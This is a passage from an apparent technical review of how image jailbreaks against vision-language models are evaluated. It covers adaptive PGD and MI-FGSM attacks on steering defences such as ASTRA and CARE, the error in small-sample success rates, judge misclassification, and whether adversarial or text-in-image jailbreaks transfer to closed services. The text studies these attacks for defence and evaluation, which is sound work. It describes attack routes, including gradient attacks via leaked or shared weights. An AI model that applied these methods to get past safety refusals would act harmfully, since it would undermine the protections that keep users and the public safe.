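The other two signs take less computation to check. A single FGSM step needs only one gradient, and it shouldn't beat thousands of smaller steps. For random sampling, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random images within the budget. Generating an answer for every image would be slow, but the tester can compute J for each in a single pass and generate answers only for the highest-scoring ones. Random noise is usually a very poor attack, so if it finds an image that produces a harmful answer where PGD found none, something is wrong with the PGD run.

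Passing all five checks makes a low attack success rate more credible but does not prove it. For steering defences, the tester can also repeat the adaptive attack while raising the steering strength from zero in small steps. At zero, the attack must reproduce the undefended success rate. The rate should then fall gradually as the strength increases. A sudden collapse at a low strength would suggest a problem with the attack's search.

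### What happened to earlier defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that presented defences described as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks, within the budgets set in the original papers, defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. Accuracy fell to 0% for four classifiers, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the seventh, although Athalye and colleagues argue that its underlying idea had no robustness either.

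The two remaining defences used adversarial training. The stronger was Mądry and colleagues' method, which still classified 47% of the test images correctly at a budget of about 8/255. This was in line with their original claim, which was more modest than many of the others. They had also run all the tests for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Developers had already run adaptive attacks on almost all of these, but all thirteen proved weaker than reported, and most were no more robust than an undefended baseline.

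This result is hard to dismiss because Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences before attacking them and reported on every one. They used only the type of attack each defence was claimed to withstand. They also shared their findings with the developers, who acknowledged the attacks in all cases but one, where nobody replied. The tools were already well known, so the original testers could have found the same weaknesses.

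Tramèr and colleagues didn't choose the thirteen defences at random, so the result doesn't show that every defence fails. They picked defences that illustrated different ideas and took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They also say that some of the techniques may help if someone builds and tests them well. Nearly all the defences were for image classifiers, where an attack only has to produce a wrong label. Getting a language model to comply with a harmful request may be harder.

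The finding that developers' adaptive tests of their own defences are often too weak does carry over. It casts doubt on ASTRA's 13.64% on MiniGPT-4, because later testers have repeatedly overturned results of this kind. ASTRA's adaptive result on Qwen2-VL stands regardless of who ran the test, because the images worked.

Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a new defence to adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial images, often made a classifier less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence prevents the training attack from reliably finding adversarial images, the model doesn't learn to resist them. A developer who combines steering with adversarial training should therefore also test each part separately.

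### Certificates and scores that need no attack

An attack can only give a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, while a certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no image within some distance of the original changes the outcome. If a valid certificate covers 70% of the prompts at a given budget, no attack within that budget can succeed on more than 30% of them.

Qi and colleagues doubt that existing certificates suit these models. Certificates require too much computation for models of this size, and most methods assume a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model can write anything. Certificates also cover only small changes, but someone attacking their own chat session can alter the picture visibly.

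Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, propose a cheaper measure designed for vision-language models. They cite work by Carlini and others from 2019 for the warning that results based on attacks may not last, because stronger attacks may exist. Their score uses no attack and no gradients. For a given image and set of prompts, an image generator makes many similar pictures, the model answers the prompts with each one, and a judge gives every answer a probability of being non-toxic, p. The image version of the score is

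R = √(π/2) · average of max(2p − 1, 0)

If three answers have p = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the terms are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and R is about 0.50. Li and colleagues state a theorem that if the original answer is non-toxic and the number of generated pictures goes to infinity, no change to the image smaller than R changes the judge's verdict to toxic.

The theorem measures the size of a change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Since p can't exceed 1, R can't exceed √(π/2), which is about 1.25. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 16/255 has a norm of about 24.3, about 19 times as large. A change with a norm of 1.25, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by less than one of the 256 colour levels. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against the attacks in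 this field's standard tests, even for a model with a perfect score.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the formula doesn't show. Suppose a model gives harmless answers with almost every picture, but harmful ones with a few rare adversarial pictures close to the original. The generator would almost never produce one of these, so the score would be nearly perfect even though a gradient attack could still find them. The proof, which Li and colleagues give in an appendix, would need an assumption that excludes such a model, for instance a limit on how quickly p can change. The guarantee also depends on the judge, so if the judge rates polite instructions for a crime as non-toxic, they count as safe.

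Li and colleagues also use the score to rank models, which doesn't require it to be a strict guarantee. They report that it ranks MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA in the same order as the success rate of Qi and colleagues' attack does, with up to 30 times less computation. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so the agreement is encouraging but could easily be luck. The score also works on closed services. Google's safety settings for Gemini changed the score significantly, and GPT-4V scored close to Gemini on its medium setting.

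The score is a weak test of a defence like ASTRA, because the generator makes ordinary pictures and ASTRA should leave the model almost unchanged on those. The score would then be close to the score without the defence, however many adversarial images the defence stopped.

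## How much error the reported rate contains

A test only estimates how often an attack succeeds, however well the attack searches. Other prompts or images would have given a different rate, and a second run with the same ones might too. The judge also misclassifies some answers, and a larger test doesn't fix this. And the measured success rate against a defended model can be close to zero because the model's answers have become useless.

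### What 55 prompts can establish

Wang and colleagues compared attacks on ASTRA, their steering defence, with 55 instructions, so one answer moves the success rate by 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. In the exact version, the upper end is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would have only a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the true rate at which a result this high or higher would have that chance. If the attack never succeeds, the lower end is 0 and the upper end p solves

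(1 − p)^55 = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 6.5%. ASTRA's 0.00% against MI-FGSM images on LLaVA-1.5 is therefore compatible with a true rate of about one in fifteen. To bring the upper end below 1%, a tester would need 368 prompts without a single success.

These are the exact intervals for some of ASTRA's jailbreak results at 16/255:

| Test | Harmful answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, MI-FGSM | 0 of 55 | 0.0% | 0% to 6.5% |
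| MiniGPT-4, PGD | 3 of 55 | 5.5% | 1.1% to 15.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, MI-FGSM | 9 of 55 | 16.4% | 7.8% to 28.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, fixed PGD images | about 7 of 110 | 6.1% | 2.6% to 12.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, adaptive PGD images | 64 of 110 | 58.2% | 48.4% to 67.5% |

The published rate for the fixed images on Qwen2-VL, 6.06%, isn't a whole number of answers out of 110, so its interval is based on the nearest count, 7. The last two intervals are far apart, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain why new images did so much better than fixed ones. Tests of this size can detect large effects, but most comparisons between defences involve gaps of a few percentage points. A tester needs about 435 separate prompts for each defence to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 5% from one of 10%.

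### Is the gap between PGD and MI-FGSM real?

On MiniGPT-4, MI-FGSM succeeded 9 times against ASTRA and PGD succeeded 3 times. If the two attacks were equally strong and the results came from separate samples of 55 prompts, a gap at least this large would appear about 12% of the time.

But both attacks used the same 55 instructions, so a sharper test is to compare them only on instructions where exactly one succeeded. Instructions where both succeeded or both failed don't show which attack is stronger. If PGD's three successes were all among MI-FGSM's nine, only MI-FGSM succeeded on the other six. Equally strong attacks would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time, as often as six coin tosses all land the same way. If the two sets of successes don't overlap, the split is nine to three, and equally strong attacks would produce one at least that lopsided about 15% of the time. The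 published totals fit both cases, so readers can't tell which is true without the results for each instruction.

Even the 3% would be weak evidence, because this gap is the largest of six. The six comparisons cover three models at two budgets each. With ASTRA in place, MI-FGSM had the higher success rate in three of them and PGD in the other three. If six independent comparisons each had a 3% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 17%. The data don't settle whether MI-FGSM is better than PGD at getting past ASTRA.

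### Prompts that share an image

The intervals above assume that each answer is independent of the others. But the 55 instructions shared 12 images, so each image presumably served four or five of them. An unusually strong image raises the success rate on every instruction paired with it, so one such image in the MI-FGSM set could account for most of the six-answer gap on MiniGPT-4.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. If groups have m members and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only

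n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent observations. With n = 55, m = 4.6 and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 32. Zero successes would then be compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 11%, instead of 6.5%. Nobody has published the correlation for these images, so 0.2 is only an illustration, but a tester could estimate it by trying every image on every prompt.

Adding more prompts helps little if the images stay the same. With 12 images and 5,500 instructions, the tester would know very precisely how well those 12 images work, but not much about other images an attacker might make. The main ASTRA test is better in this respect because it uses 30 images for 110 prompts.

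### One random image or the best of thirty

In that main test, each prompt meets one randomly chosen image. The result is an average over images, and an attacker with 30 images doesn't have to stop after the first one fails. If 6% of attempts succeed and all attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 works is

1 − 0.94^30 ≈ 84%

This almost certainly overstates the danger, because it gives every prompt the same 6% chance, when some requests are easier to get answered than others. At the opposite extreme, 6% of the prompts would succeed with every image and the rest with none, so trying 30 images instead of one would gain the attacker nothing.

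*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) covers the ground in between. It gives each prompt its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Here are four ways in which an average of 6% could arise:

| How success varies between prompts | One attempt | At least one success in 30 |
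|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 6% chance | 6% | 84% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.3, β = 4.7 | 6% | 46% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.06, β = 0.94 | 6% | 22% |
| 6% of prompts always succeed, the rest never | 6% | 6% |

One attempt per prompt can't distinguish these four cases, because they all produce the same figure. A few attempts per prompt are enough to start estimating the spread. The direct method is to run all 30 images on all 110 prompts, which takes 3,300 answers per budget, and report the share of prompts on which at least one image worked. That share would show whether a residual rate of 6% comes from a few requests that the defence never protects or from many that it protects most of the time.

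A paper has to state whether its success rate is for one attempt per prompt or for at least one success in several attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a published comparison in which one attack on a text model scored 89% with 392 attempts per prompt and another scored 31% with one. They also sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 harmful prompts, with no attack except a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, the judge labelled at least one answer harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and prompts with one answer per prompt.

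Temperature therefore matters more when the rate counts the best of several answers than when it counts a single answer. In another of their experiments, the rate for single answers stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on some prompts and raised it on others from practically zero to a small chance, which is enough when the attacker can keep trying.

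### CARE's two figures for one test

Repeating a whole test shows how much its result varies, but few of these papers report the spread between runs. Some of ASTRA's figures look like averages over several runs. A rate of 0.61%, for instance, is 1 answer in 165, which would fit three runs of 55 prompts. Wang and colleagues report no margins of error for these averages. Averaging three runs on the same prompts reduces the random variation from sampling answers, but it estimates the rate less precisely than one run on 165 different prompts would.

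Another source of uncertainty is disagreement between tables in the same paper. Fu and colleagues report two attack success rates with CARE, the defence that removes a whole subspace of activations. For LLaVA-OneVision under the jailbreak attack with PGD at 64/255, the rate is 8.46% in the main results and 15.12% in the table that tests CARE's parts. Both tables list 65.15% for the undefended model, so they appear to describe the same test.

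The 6.66-point difference is larger than CARE's lead over ASTRA in seven of the eight PGD jailbreak results in the main table. ASTRA's rate in this cell is 14.85%, so CARE either beats ASTRA by 6.4 points or does very slightly worse, depending on which of CARE's two figures is right.

Other entries also differ between the two tables. CARE's toxicity result at 64/255 on the same model is 12.78 in one and 14.78 in the other. On JailBreakV, the attack success rate against undefended LLaVA-OneVision is 45.71% in the main table and 22.03% in the second. With CARE, the rate is 7.03% in both, so the defence lowered it by either 39 points or 15.

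The gap most likely comes from copying errors. The number 15.12 also appears in the main table as CARE's toxicity result at 16/255, and 8.46 appears again in a third table as a jailbreak result for Qwen2.5-VL that is 10.68 in the other two tables. If these are copying errors, the gap doesn't measure how much the test varies from run to run, but it still limits what a reader can conclude from a lead of two or three points. Publishing the individual answers and verdicts would let anyone recompute the rates.

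### How judges err

The oldest kind of automatic judge searches an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *HarmBench* (2024) notes that AdvBench came with such a judge. This kind of judge counts an irrelevant answer as a success because it contains no refusal. It can also miss real successes. In one of ASTRA's published examples, undefended LLaVA-1.5 gives a plan for a financial crime and then adds that such conduct is illegal. A judge with "illegal" on its phrase list would count that answer as a refusal.

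Toxicity classifiers make errors because they rate an answer's wording rather than whether it complies with the request. Language models used as judges can take the request into account, but they are sensitive to style and sometimes misclassify discussion of a harmful subject as help with it.

Early measurements of these judges were reassuring. *HarmBench* compared its own classifier with human labels and found it about as accurate as GPT-4, whose verdicts it was trained on. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the StrongREJECT judge, measured bias as the average difference between a judge's score and a human's. It found almost no bias in StrongREJECT or the HarmBench classifier. But a judge that makes many errors can still have an average bias near zero if its overly harsh and overly lenient scores cancel out.

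More recently, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared judges with human labels on a dataset called JailbreakQR. The HarmBench classifier, which supplies most of the jailbreak rates for steering defences, agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, so it was wrong about nearly one in eight. StrongREJECT agreed on 89.5%, and JADES, the best of those tested, on 92.3%. JADES also wrongly flagged the smallest share of harmless answers, 5.8%.

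### What judge errors do to a low rate

If a is the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average

reported rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make equally safe models look different. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because most of the judge's errors on the first are missed harmful answers and most of its errors on the second are false alarms. The same could happen with one model before and after a defence, since steering changes how the answers read.

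When the true rate is low, false alarms can make up most of the reported rate. If t is 90% and f is 6%, a true rate of 60% is reported as 56.4%, which is close, but a true rate of 1% is reported as 6.8%. A perfectly safe model would score 6%, about the same as ASTRA's result on Qwen2-VL.

f may have been lower in that test. With ordinary photographs and no defence, the HarmBench classifier flagged none of Qwen2-VL's 110 answers, so it evidently classifies that model's ordinary refusals well. Judges are more likely to misclassify the half-compliant or confused answers that attacks and defences tend to produce.

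A defence looks better than it is when the judge misses harmful answers. If 10% of answers are harmful and the judge catches only 60% of them, with no false alarms, the reported rate is 6%. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measures missed harmful answers and false alarms separately, before and after changing the style of the answers or altering them to fool the judge. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure.

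The prompts can also be mislabelled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test. When a model answers a harmless prompt, the test wrongly counts the answer as a successful attack.

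### Judges under attack

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, then use it on answers from models under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether the judge is as accurate on those answers. The study ran five text-based attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. It then measured the accuracy of four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

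The title is a little stronger than the evidence. To save labelling time, the study kept only answers that StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left only harmless answers that StrongREJECT had misjudged. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would therefore score exactly 50% on the balanced subset. The result shows that judges do badly on difficult cases and tend to make the same mistakes, not that they are wrong about half of all answers.

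The study also recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. The size of that correction is unclear because the study counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. A reported rate of 50% would shrink to 11% if the counts are right, since precision would be 22%, and to 39% if the percentages are right. The study mentions that answers became rarer as the harmfulness rating rose, which favours the counts.

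Nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as harmless, so the study can't show how many harmful ones it missed. Missed harmful answers are the more important error for someone judging a defence. The study also left out defences, and notes that a defence that makes a model produce garbled text might cause judges to make more errors.

Using several judges does not always correct errors. For some requests in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong. The wording of a judge's instructions also matters. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing only the prompt template changed judges' resistance to manipulation by up to 40 points. A paper should therefore identify the exact judge it used and publish the instructions.

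False alarms also add up when an attacker gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 30 harmless answers 83% of the time. A test that counts a prompt as broken when any of 30 images succeeds could then report an attack success rate of about 83% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Human reviewers should check the flagged answers before counting a prompt as broken.

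In most of these tests, people could read every answer. With 110 prompts, the defended and undefended models produce 220 answers, which two readers could label in about a day without knowing which model wrote which. For larger tests, the readers can label a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers from each condition and estimate t and f separately for each condition.

### Safe answers and broken ones

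A model that refuses everything or writes gibberish has an attack success rate of zero. ASTRA's published examples include a clear, polite refusal from Qwen2-VL and the irrelevant lizard description from LLaVA-1.5 mentioned earlier. Defended LLaVA-1.5 responds to a toxicity prompt by starting to repeat the sentence, breaking off mid-word and then describing a lizard.

Wang and colleagues checked for broken answers with perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

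perplexity = exp( −(1/L) · [log p(y₁) + … + log p(y_L)] )

where each p is the probability of a token given those before it. A perplexity of 8 means that the language model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Random words score very high. These are the results under the perturbed images:

| Model | Jailbreak prompts, no defence | Jailbreak prompts, ASTRA | Toxicity prompts, no defence | Toxicity prompts, ASTRA |
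|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 3.95 | 5.82 | 51.42 | 10.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.68 | 8.59 | 63.68 | 59.28 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.80 | 8.86 | 140.44 | 40.14 |

On the jailbreak prompts, perplexity rose for every model and more than doubled for LLaVA-1.5, but it stayed low. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the defended models consistently give valid responses. The low figures rule out widespread gibberish but not irrelevant answers, because a fluent description of a lizard is also highly predictable text. Low perplexity may even be a bad sign, since a model that repeats one stock sentence would have very low perplexity.

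Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts. On XSTest, the source of the 250 harmless prompts mentioned earlier, Qwen2-VL complied with 73.6% without ASTRA and 74.0% with it. LLaVA-1.5 went from 98.0% to 98.8%, and MiniGPT-4 stayed at 87.6%. The largest change is two prompts. But Wang and colleagues measured compliance by searching for refusal phrases, so an irrelevant answer would have counted as compliance. The result is good evidence that ASTRA doesn't make the models refuse more, but much weaker evidence that they still answer the question.

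MM-Vet fills part of that gap because GPT-4 grades the content of each answer. ASTRA's largest loss on it was about 2 points, on LLaVA-1.5. The test had 100 questions, so a 2-point loss is equivalent to two fully correct answers becoming wrong. A sample of that size can rule out a collapse, but it can't distinguish a slight loss from none.

CARE's loss of about 6% on Qwen2.5-VL may be partly avoidable. The defence uses ordinary photographs to select which activations to protect, and when Fu and colleagues added 500 pictures from another source, the MM-Vet score rose from 61.40 to 63.79. The rise in refusals on harmless prompts that look suspicious, about one extra refusal for every fifteen prompts, is harder to dismiss. Those prompts come from OR-Bench-1k, and if the set has around 1,000 of them, as its name suggests, chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

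All these usefulness tests share a gap, because they use ordinary images. A defence that breaks the model only when it meets an adversarial image would pass every one of them. The tester can find this out by pairing adversarial images with harmless questions, such as what animal the picture shows. This is how four kinds of defended model would do:

| Behaviour of the defended model | Attack success | XSTest, scored by refusal phrases | MM-Vet | Harmless question with an adversarial image |
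|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Gives fluent but irrelevant answers to everything | 0% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Gives irrelevant answers only to adversarial images | 0% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Refuses harmful requests and answers the rest | 0% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A description of the picture shouldn't happen to answer the question. Defended LLaVA-1.5 would get full marks for naming the lizard, so "How many legs can you see?" would be a better test. For the harmful prompts, readers can check whether each answer the judge passed is a refusal, a relevant safe answer, or irrelevant or unreadable.

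## What a white-box result says about other attacks and other models

Almost every success rate so far comes from testers who had the model's weights. Most people who send images to a commercial chatbot don't have them, and some of the attacks they could try need no gradients. How relevant a white-box result is to their attacks depends on whether adversarial images work on models other than the one they were made on, and whether a defence against such images also stops other attacks.

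### Who can compute the gradient

What an attacker can do with an adversarial image depends on who runs the model as well as on who has the weights:

| Situation | Can the attacker compute gradients? | Relevance of a white-box test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone runs an open model on their own computer | Yes | Low, because they can remove the defence or retrain the model |
| A company runs an open model and customers upload images | Yes, except through parts the company keeps secret | High |
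| A company runs a model with secret weights | Only on other models | Disputed |
| Someone steals or leaks those weights | Yes | High |

The white-box test fits a company running an open model particularly well, because its customers can download the same weights, use them to make an attack image and upload it, but they can't switch off the company's defence.

The person who makes the image may also be different from the person who asks the question. For example, an insurer's assistant may read photographs that strangers attach to their claims. Employees may look at those photographs too, so a small perturbation budget is realistic there.

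### Does secrecy protect a closed model?

An image within the perturbation budget that gets the model to comply works no matter who uploads it. Access to the weights only makes such images easier to find, so keeping the weights secret doesn't remove any of them. The true worst case for a white-box attacker is therefore also an upper bound on what attackers without the weights can achieve with the same budget and prompts.

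If a closed model's weights leak, outsiders can compute exact gradients, use them to make attack images, and upload the images to the service. Even without a leak, they can compute part of the gradient if the model shares its encoder with an open one.

On the other hand, a high white-box rate only shows that harmful images exist. A customer of a closed service has to make an image on another model and hope it transfers, or search without gradients by uploading many variations. The gradient-free search described earlier ran for 50,000 iterations, which a service might notice and block. If it does, and transfer rarely works, a model with a white-box rate of 60% could be hard to attack in practice.

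### Forty open models and very little transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested transfer on more than 40 open models, including 18 new ones they released. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that combines different encoders, language models and training recipes, so they could change one part of a model at a time.

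They optimised each image to make harmful answers more likely, then tried it on other models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. They compared the scores for each optimised image with those for its starting image, so a model that already answered harmful requests would not count as transfer.

In a test of 30 models attacked one at a time, every image worked on the model it was made for and none worked on any other, even when the two models had the same encoder or the same language model. In a second test, each image was made against one of three groups of eight models. It worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one.

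Adversarial images transfer much more easily between image classifiers, especially with momentum.

Schaeffer and colleagues next tried models that were almost copies of each other. With no attack, the harmfulness score was roughly 15% to 30%, depending on the test, and on the attacked model it reached about 87.5%. The target models gave these results:

| Difference between the target and the attacked model | Result on the target |
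|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | Partial transfer: the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Same starting weights, but training began with a separate stage for the connector | No transfer |
| Same model after three passes through the training data instead of one | Slight transfer: about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |

Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer only when they attacked eight near-copies of the target together. Even then, transfer failed on the model with the separate connector stage. They call the near-copies "highly similar" but have no mathematical definition of the term, so nobody can use it to predict whether an image will transfer to a new model.

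An outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed model. The results therefore support the view that white-box rates overstate the risk to closed services, at least from this kind of attack. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that transferable images exist. They lacked the resources to try more sophisticated searches, and a failed search is weak evidence of robustness here too.

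One of their suggested explanations is that the attacker has too much freedom. There are far more possible images than strings of text, so the search may find an image that exploits separate quirks in each of the eight models rather than a weakness they share. But image classifiers also take inputs with hundreds of thousands of colour values, and adversarial images transfer between them, so this can't be the whole explanation.

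### Why the connector may block transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different explanation. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network can compute exactly the same outputs from different internal vectors, as long as its w changes to match. Any change to the input then changes both networks' outputs in the same way, but making the same change to their internal vectors usually doesn't, because the networks use different coordinates.

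Suppose one network stores two numbers and outputs the first. A second network stores the same numbers in reverse order and outputs the one in second position, so both networks give the same output. Adding 1 to the number in first position raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second network's output.

If the second network's coordinates are a random rotation of the first's, the size of the effect that carries over is on average about

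√(2 / (πH))

of the original, where H is the length of the vectors. With H = 4,096, that is just over 1%. The effect is also as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that images fed to a vision-language model behave like changes to its internal vectors. Two models can receive the same image file, but each model's connector turns it into vectors in its own way. When they compared several models, no two had similar vectors just after the connector. An attack that optimised those vectors directly, leaving out the encoder and the connector, did transfer to other models.

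A customer who can only upload a picture can't insert vectors after the connector, so the experiment helps explain why transfer fails but doesn't show how an outsider could make it work. It also fits the earlier result that a separate training stage for the connector was enough to prevent transfer. The two results aren't fully independent, because Schaeffer worked on both papers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a random rotation.

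The theory predicts that attacks on internal vectors should transfer between close relatives. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 13 versions of a small Llama 3 language model, consisting of the original and checkpoints from further training on three datasets. They optimised soft prompts, which are series of vectors placed before the prompt. These attacks transferred consistently, often with the same success rate as on the source model. The average cosine similarity between two versions' internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models developed independently.

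The soft-prompt test didn't involve images, so it is only indirect evidence about image attacks. But together with the partial transfer between near-copies, it gives reason for caution to a company that lightly retrains an open model and keeps the new weights secret. Outsiders still have the original weights, and an attack developed on those weights may also work on the retrained model.

### Transfer that defeats refusals

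More recent work has found that some image jailbreaks do transfer to other models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attack raised average success on AdvBench from 5.96% to 52.19% across five open models not used to make it, and from 20.00% to 32.26% on milder requests across three small closed models.

The attack also rewords the prompt, so the image doesn't account for the whole increase. On LLaVA-1.6, the reworded prompts succeeded 91.15% of the time without the image and 92.88% with it. On Qwen2.5-VL, where the image accounted for nearly all of the successes, the rates were 0.38% without it and 35.77% with it.

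The main results don't separate the two effects for the closed models, which were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and no longer current. Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 50 prompts, which would mean the attack produced only five to seven more harmful answers per model. Cui and colleagues also left the most harmful requests out of this test. The results are some evidence that image jailbreaks can work on closed services, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed against the strongest models of late 2026.

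The same comparison shows why a transfer rate needs a baseline. An image made with Qi and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 41.46% on five other open models, using requests from the SafeBench benchmark, but the rate was already 40.57% without any attack. MMJ-Bench's main results for transferred images lack this baseline, so some of the success in those results may also be unrelated to the attack.

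The image in Cui and colleagues' comparison was also a poor test of transfer because it didn't work on Qwen2-VL, the model used to make it. It succeeded on 0.95% of the SafeBench requests on that model, compared with 18.41% without an attack, so it can't show whether working images transfer. A transfer test should report the success rate on the source model as well as the rates on the target with and without the attack.

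### Transfer that changes what a model sees

Transfer works much better when the attacker only wants the model to misdescribe a picture. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that images made on open encoders changed how closed models described them in 60% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

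These figures measure whether the model's description matches a different picture that the attacker chose. They aren't jailbreak rates, because the test includes no harmful request for the model to refuse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could describe the attacker's picture nearly every time and still refuse every harmful request sent with an attacked image.

Misdescription may transfer more easily because encoders learn from similar pictures and use broadly similar features to recognise, say, a dog. Getting past a refusal also depends on how the language model responds to the image tokens, and those responses may differ much more between models. This is only a plausible reading of the two sets of results, since no experiment here compares both goals on the same models.

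Someone attacking their own chat session gains little from making a harmless photograph look like another picture to the model, because they could upload the other picture instead. The disguise is more useful when a person also checks the image, as with the insurance claims. A company with such a system should worry about these results even if its model reliably refuses harmful requests.

### Attacks that don't alter pixels

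Structured images, which show the harmful request in plain view, need neither gradients nor transfer. Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA against such images from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with matching pictures, and against GCG, an attack that changes only the written prompt. These are the attack success rates without and with ASTRA, with PGD images for comparison:

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
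|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scene | 13.75% → 3.75% | 20.00% → 11.25% | 18.75% → 8.75% |
| Written text in the picture | 43.75% → 11.25% | 38.75% → 33.75% | 22.50% → 6.25% |
| Scene and text together | 43.25% → 8.75% | 61.25% → 40.00% | 55.00% → 25.00% |
| GCG (text only) | 58.18% → 9.09% | 81.82% → 30.91% | 92.73% → 14.55% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 70.91% → 5.45% | 74.55% → 21.82% | 69.09% → 1.82% |

ASTRA lowered every attack success rate, so its protection isn't limited to the kind of image used to build it. But on all three models, it prevented a larger share of the successful PGD attacks than of any other kind. On Qwen2-VL, it prevented 71% of the successful PGD attacks and only 35% of those that combined a scene with text.

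Nearly all the percentages for the pictures fit a sample of 80 prompts per type. If that was the sample size, ASTRA prevented 17 of the 49 harmful answers to the combined pictures on Qwen2-VL. It prevented 4 of the 31 harmful answers to pictures of written text, and a reduction that small could easily be chance.

ASTRA kept most of its effect on MiniGPT-4, about half on LLaVA-1.5 and the least on Qwen2-VL, both here and when Wang and colleagues optimised jailbreak images against the defence itself at 16/255. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six, so this agreement is only a hint. Still, the defence looked better on Qwen2-VL against the fixed PGD images than in either of these tests.

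Protection against perturbed images carries over only partly to images of written requests, as one would expect. The pattern in a perturbed image has little to do with what the picture shows, so a defence can try to remove the pattern and keep the content. When a harmful request is written in the image, the request is the content. Even an encoder that resisted perturbations perfectly would have to pass the words on accurately, because users need the model to read signs and documents. The refusal has to come from the language model, or from a filter that checks the request or the answer.

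GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to change, so the GCG results aren't evidence about attacks without gradients. They do show that ASTRA works to some extent against attacks on the text. As with the PGD images in the table, Wang and colleagues probably optimised the GCG prompts against the undefended model, so an adaptive text attack might do better than 30.91% on Qwen2-VL.

Text attacks may also be more dangerous to closed services than perturbed images. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of text on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them on 14 others, without any images. Success ranged from 0% on some targets to 100% on others, and transfer seemed better when the models shared a language model. A developer who tests only image attacks could miss text attacks that outsiders can transfer more easily.

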